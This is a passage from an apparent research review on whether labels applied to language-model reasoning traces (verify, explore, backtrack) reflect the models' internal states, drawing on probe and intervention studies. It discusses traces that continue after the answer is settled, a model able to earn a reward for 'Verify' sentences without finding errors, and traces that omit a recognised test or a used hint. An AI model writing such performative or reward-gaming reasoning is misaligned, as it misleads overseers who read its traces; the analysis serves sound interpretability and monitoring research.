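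This analysis covers only checks that led to a correction, so it doesn't show how often a check catches an error. The 64% is also odd, because it means that, according to the judge, most of the steps the model "corrected" were already right.

The team's results for reflection are easier to interpret. Steps that the model later approved were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% for steps it doubted or rejected. A label for doubt is therefore evidence of weaker reasoning, although nearly half of the steps the model doubted or rejected were correct.

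### Links that readers see

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on the earlier of two steps linked by ReasoningFlow's coders when it writes the later one. They used a method from Thought Anchors, which blocks the model from using an earlier step and measures how much its predictions for the words of a later step change. A large change suggests that the later step depends on the earlier one.

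These measurements predicted the labelled links better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the nearest ones before it. The match came mostly from the tendency of both labelled and measured links to connect nearby steps.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the causal structure doesn't reflect the structure of the text. That may be right, but both sides of the comparison are noisy. The machine coder that drew the links in the text was much less accurate at this than at labeling step types. On the causal side, Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a step puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training, and their blocking and resampling measures correlate at only 0.20. Blocking one statement of a result may also have little effect if the model has restated it elsewhere. We should therefore expect a weak match even if readers and the model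 rely on many of the same links.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A label such as Explore suggests that the model hasn't yet decided on an answer. Boppana and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at any point in the trace. They compared the probes with a language model that read the trace so far and identified which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

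On MMLU's general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, well before the reader could. One question was about what people meant by "New World Order". The probe put over 90% on one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A coder would reasonably label this as recalling information and weighing alternatives. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together, very closely for DeepSeek-R1 and less so for GPT-OSS. The same label may therefore be accurate on hard questions but misleading on easy ones.

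The team also had a language model label backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is too strong, because the rate in the confident traces was still a little under half the rate in the others. The difference is still evidence that the labels reflect real uncertainty to some degree.

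The timing was less consistent. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, reversed for GPT-OSS, and varied with the number of steps examined. Many reconsiderations in a trace suggest some real uncertainty, but a single "wait" doesn't show when the model switched answers.

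In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison across nine models and seven sets of questions. At each step they recorded whether the model's internal state gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had already appeared in the trace. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58% were Confabulated Steps, in which the text continues while the internal estimate barely changes.

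The overall figure of 61.9% is not corrected for chance, and the rate varies from 4% for one model on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 92% for another on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate was between 69% and 82% for all nine models, which fits Boppana's finding that traces follow the model's beliefs more closely on hard science questions.

The label Confabulated Steps may also be too broad. A step counts as a mismatch if the model seems committed before the answer appears, or if the answer has appeared but the internal estimate is low. The correct answer can appear early simply because the model lists the options. If the estimate then stays low, the steps that follow would fit the main definition of Confabulated Steps, even though the model hasn't settled on an answer.

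The team's interventions are more persuasive. When they replaced the text of steps that met only this definition, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another test, cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Position could explain part of that difference, since a later cut leaves more reasoning in place. The tests suggest that models often write reasoning they no longer need, even if 58% is a poor estimate of how often.

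A trace can be useful without accurately describing the model's internal state. Li and colleagues found that writing a trace tended to improve accuracy most where the text matched the internal state least (a correlation of −0.42), although much of this correlation comes from ProsQA.

### If the labels only describe text

Many researchers reply that they claim only to describe the text. Chen and colleagues call their categories "descriptive templates" for observable behaviour and say they don't explain the model's internal mechanisms. Jeong and colleagues likewise treat theirs as approximate labels for functions that the text expresses.

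This position is sound and sufficient for many purposes. A developer can use the labels to see how training changed a model's writing, and a safety team can use them to find passages that a person should read. The labels can also predict errors, as the figures for reflection show, and those predictions are useful as long as they are accurate on new traces.

Researchers tend to draw conclusions that go beyond the labels. For example, calling a double-check superficial is a claim about what it does, and Chen and colleagues could support that claim only by also looking at the answers. The table lists what some common conclusions require besides reliable labels.

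| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Model A writes more checking sentences than model B. | None |
| Traces that express a lot of doubt are more often wrong. | A test on new traces |
| The model catches its mistakes by checking. | Errors inserted into traces, to see whether the checks find them |
| The plan determined the answer. | Runs in which a different plan replaces it |
| The model was still undecided when it wrote "I'm not sure". | A measure of its internal state at that moment |

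The modest claim gives the least protection in training. If a developer rewards a model for sentences that a coder labels Verify, the model can earn the reward by writing more of those sentences without finding more errors. Rewarding the model for correcting inserted errors would make the reward harder to earn with words alone.

Missing labels need the same caution. A coder may correctly record that a trace doesn't mention a test, or a hint that the researcher planted, even though the model recognised the test or used the hint.
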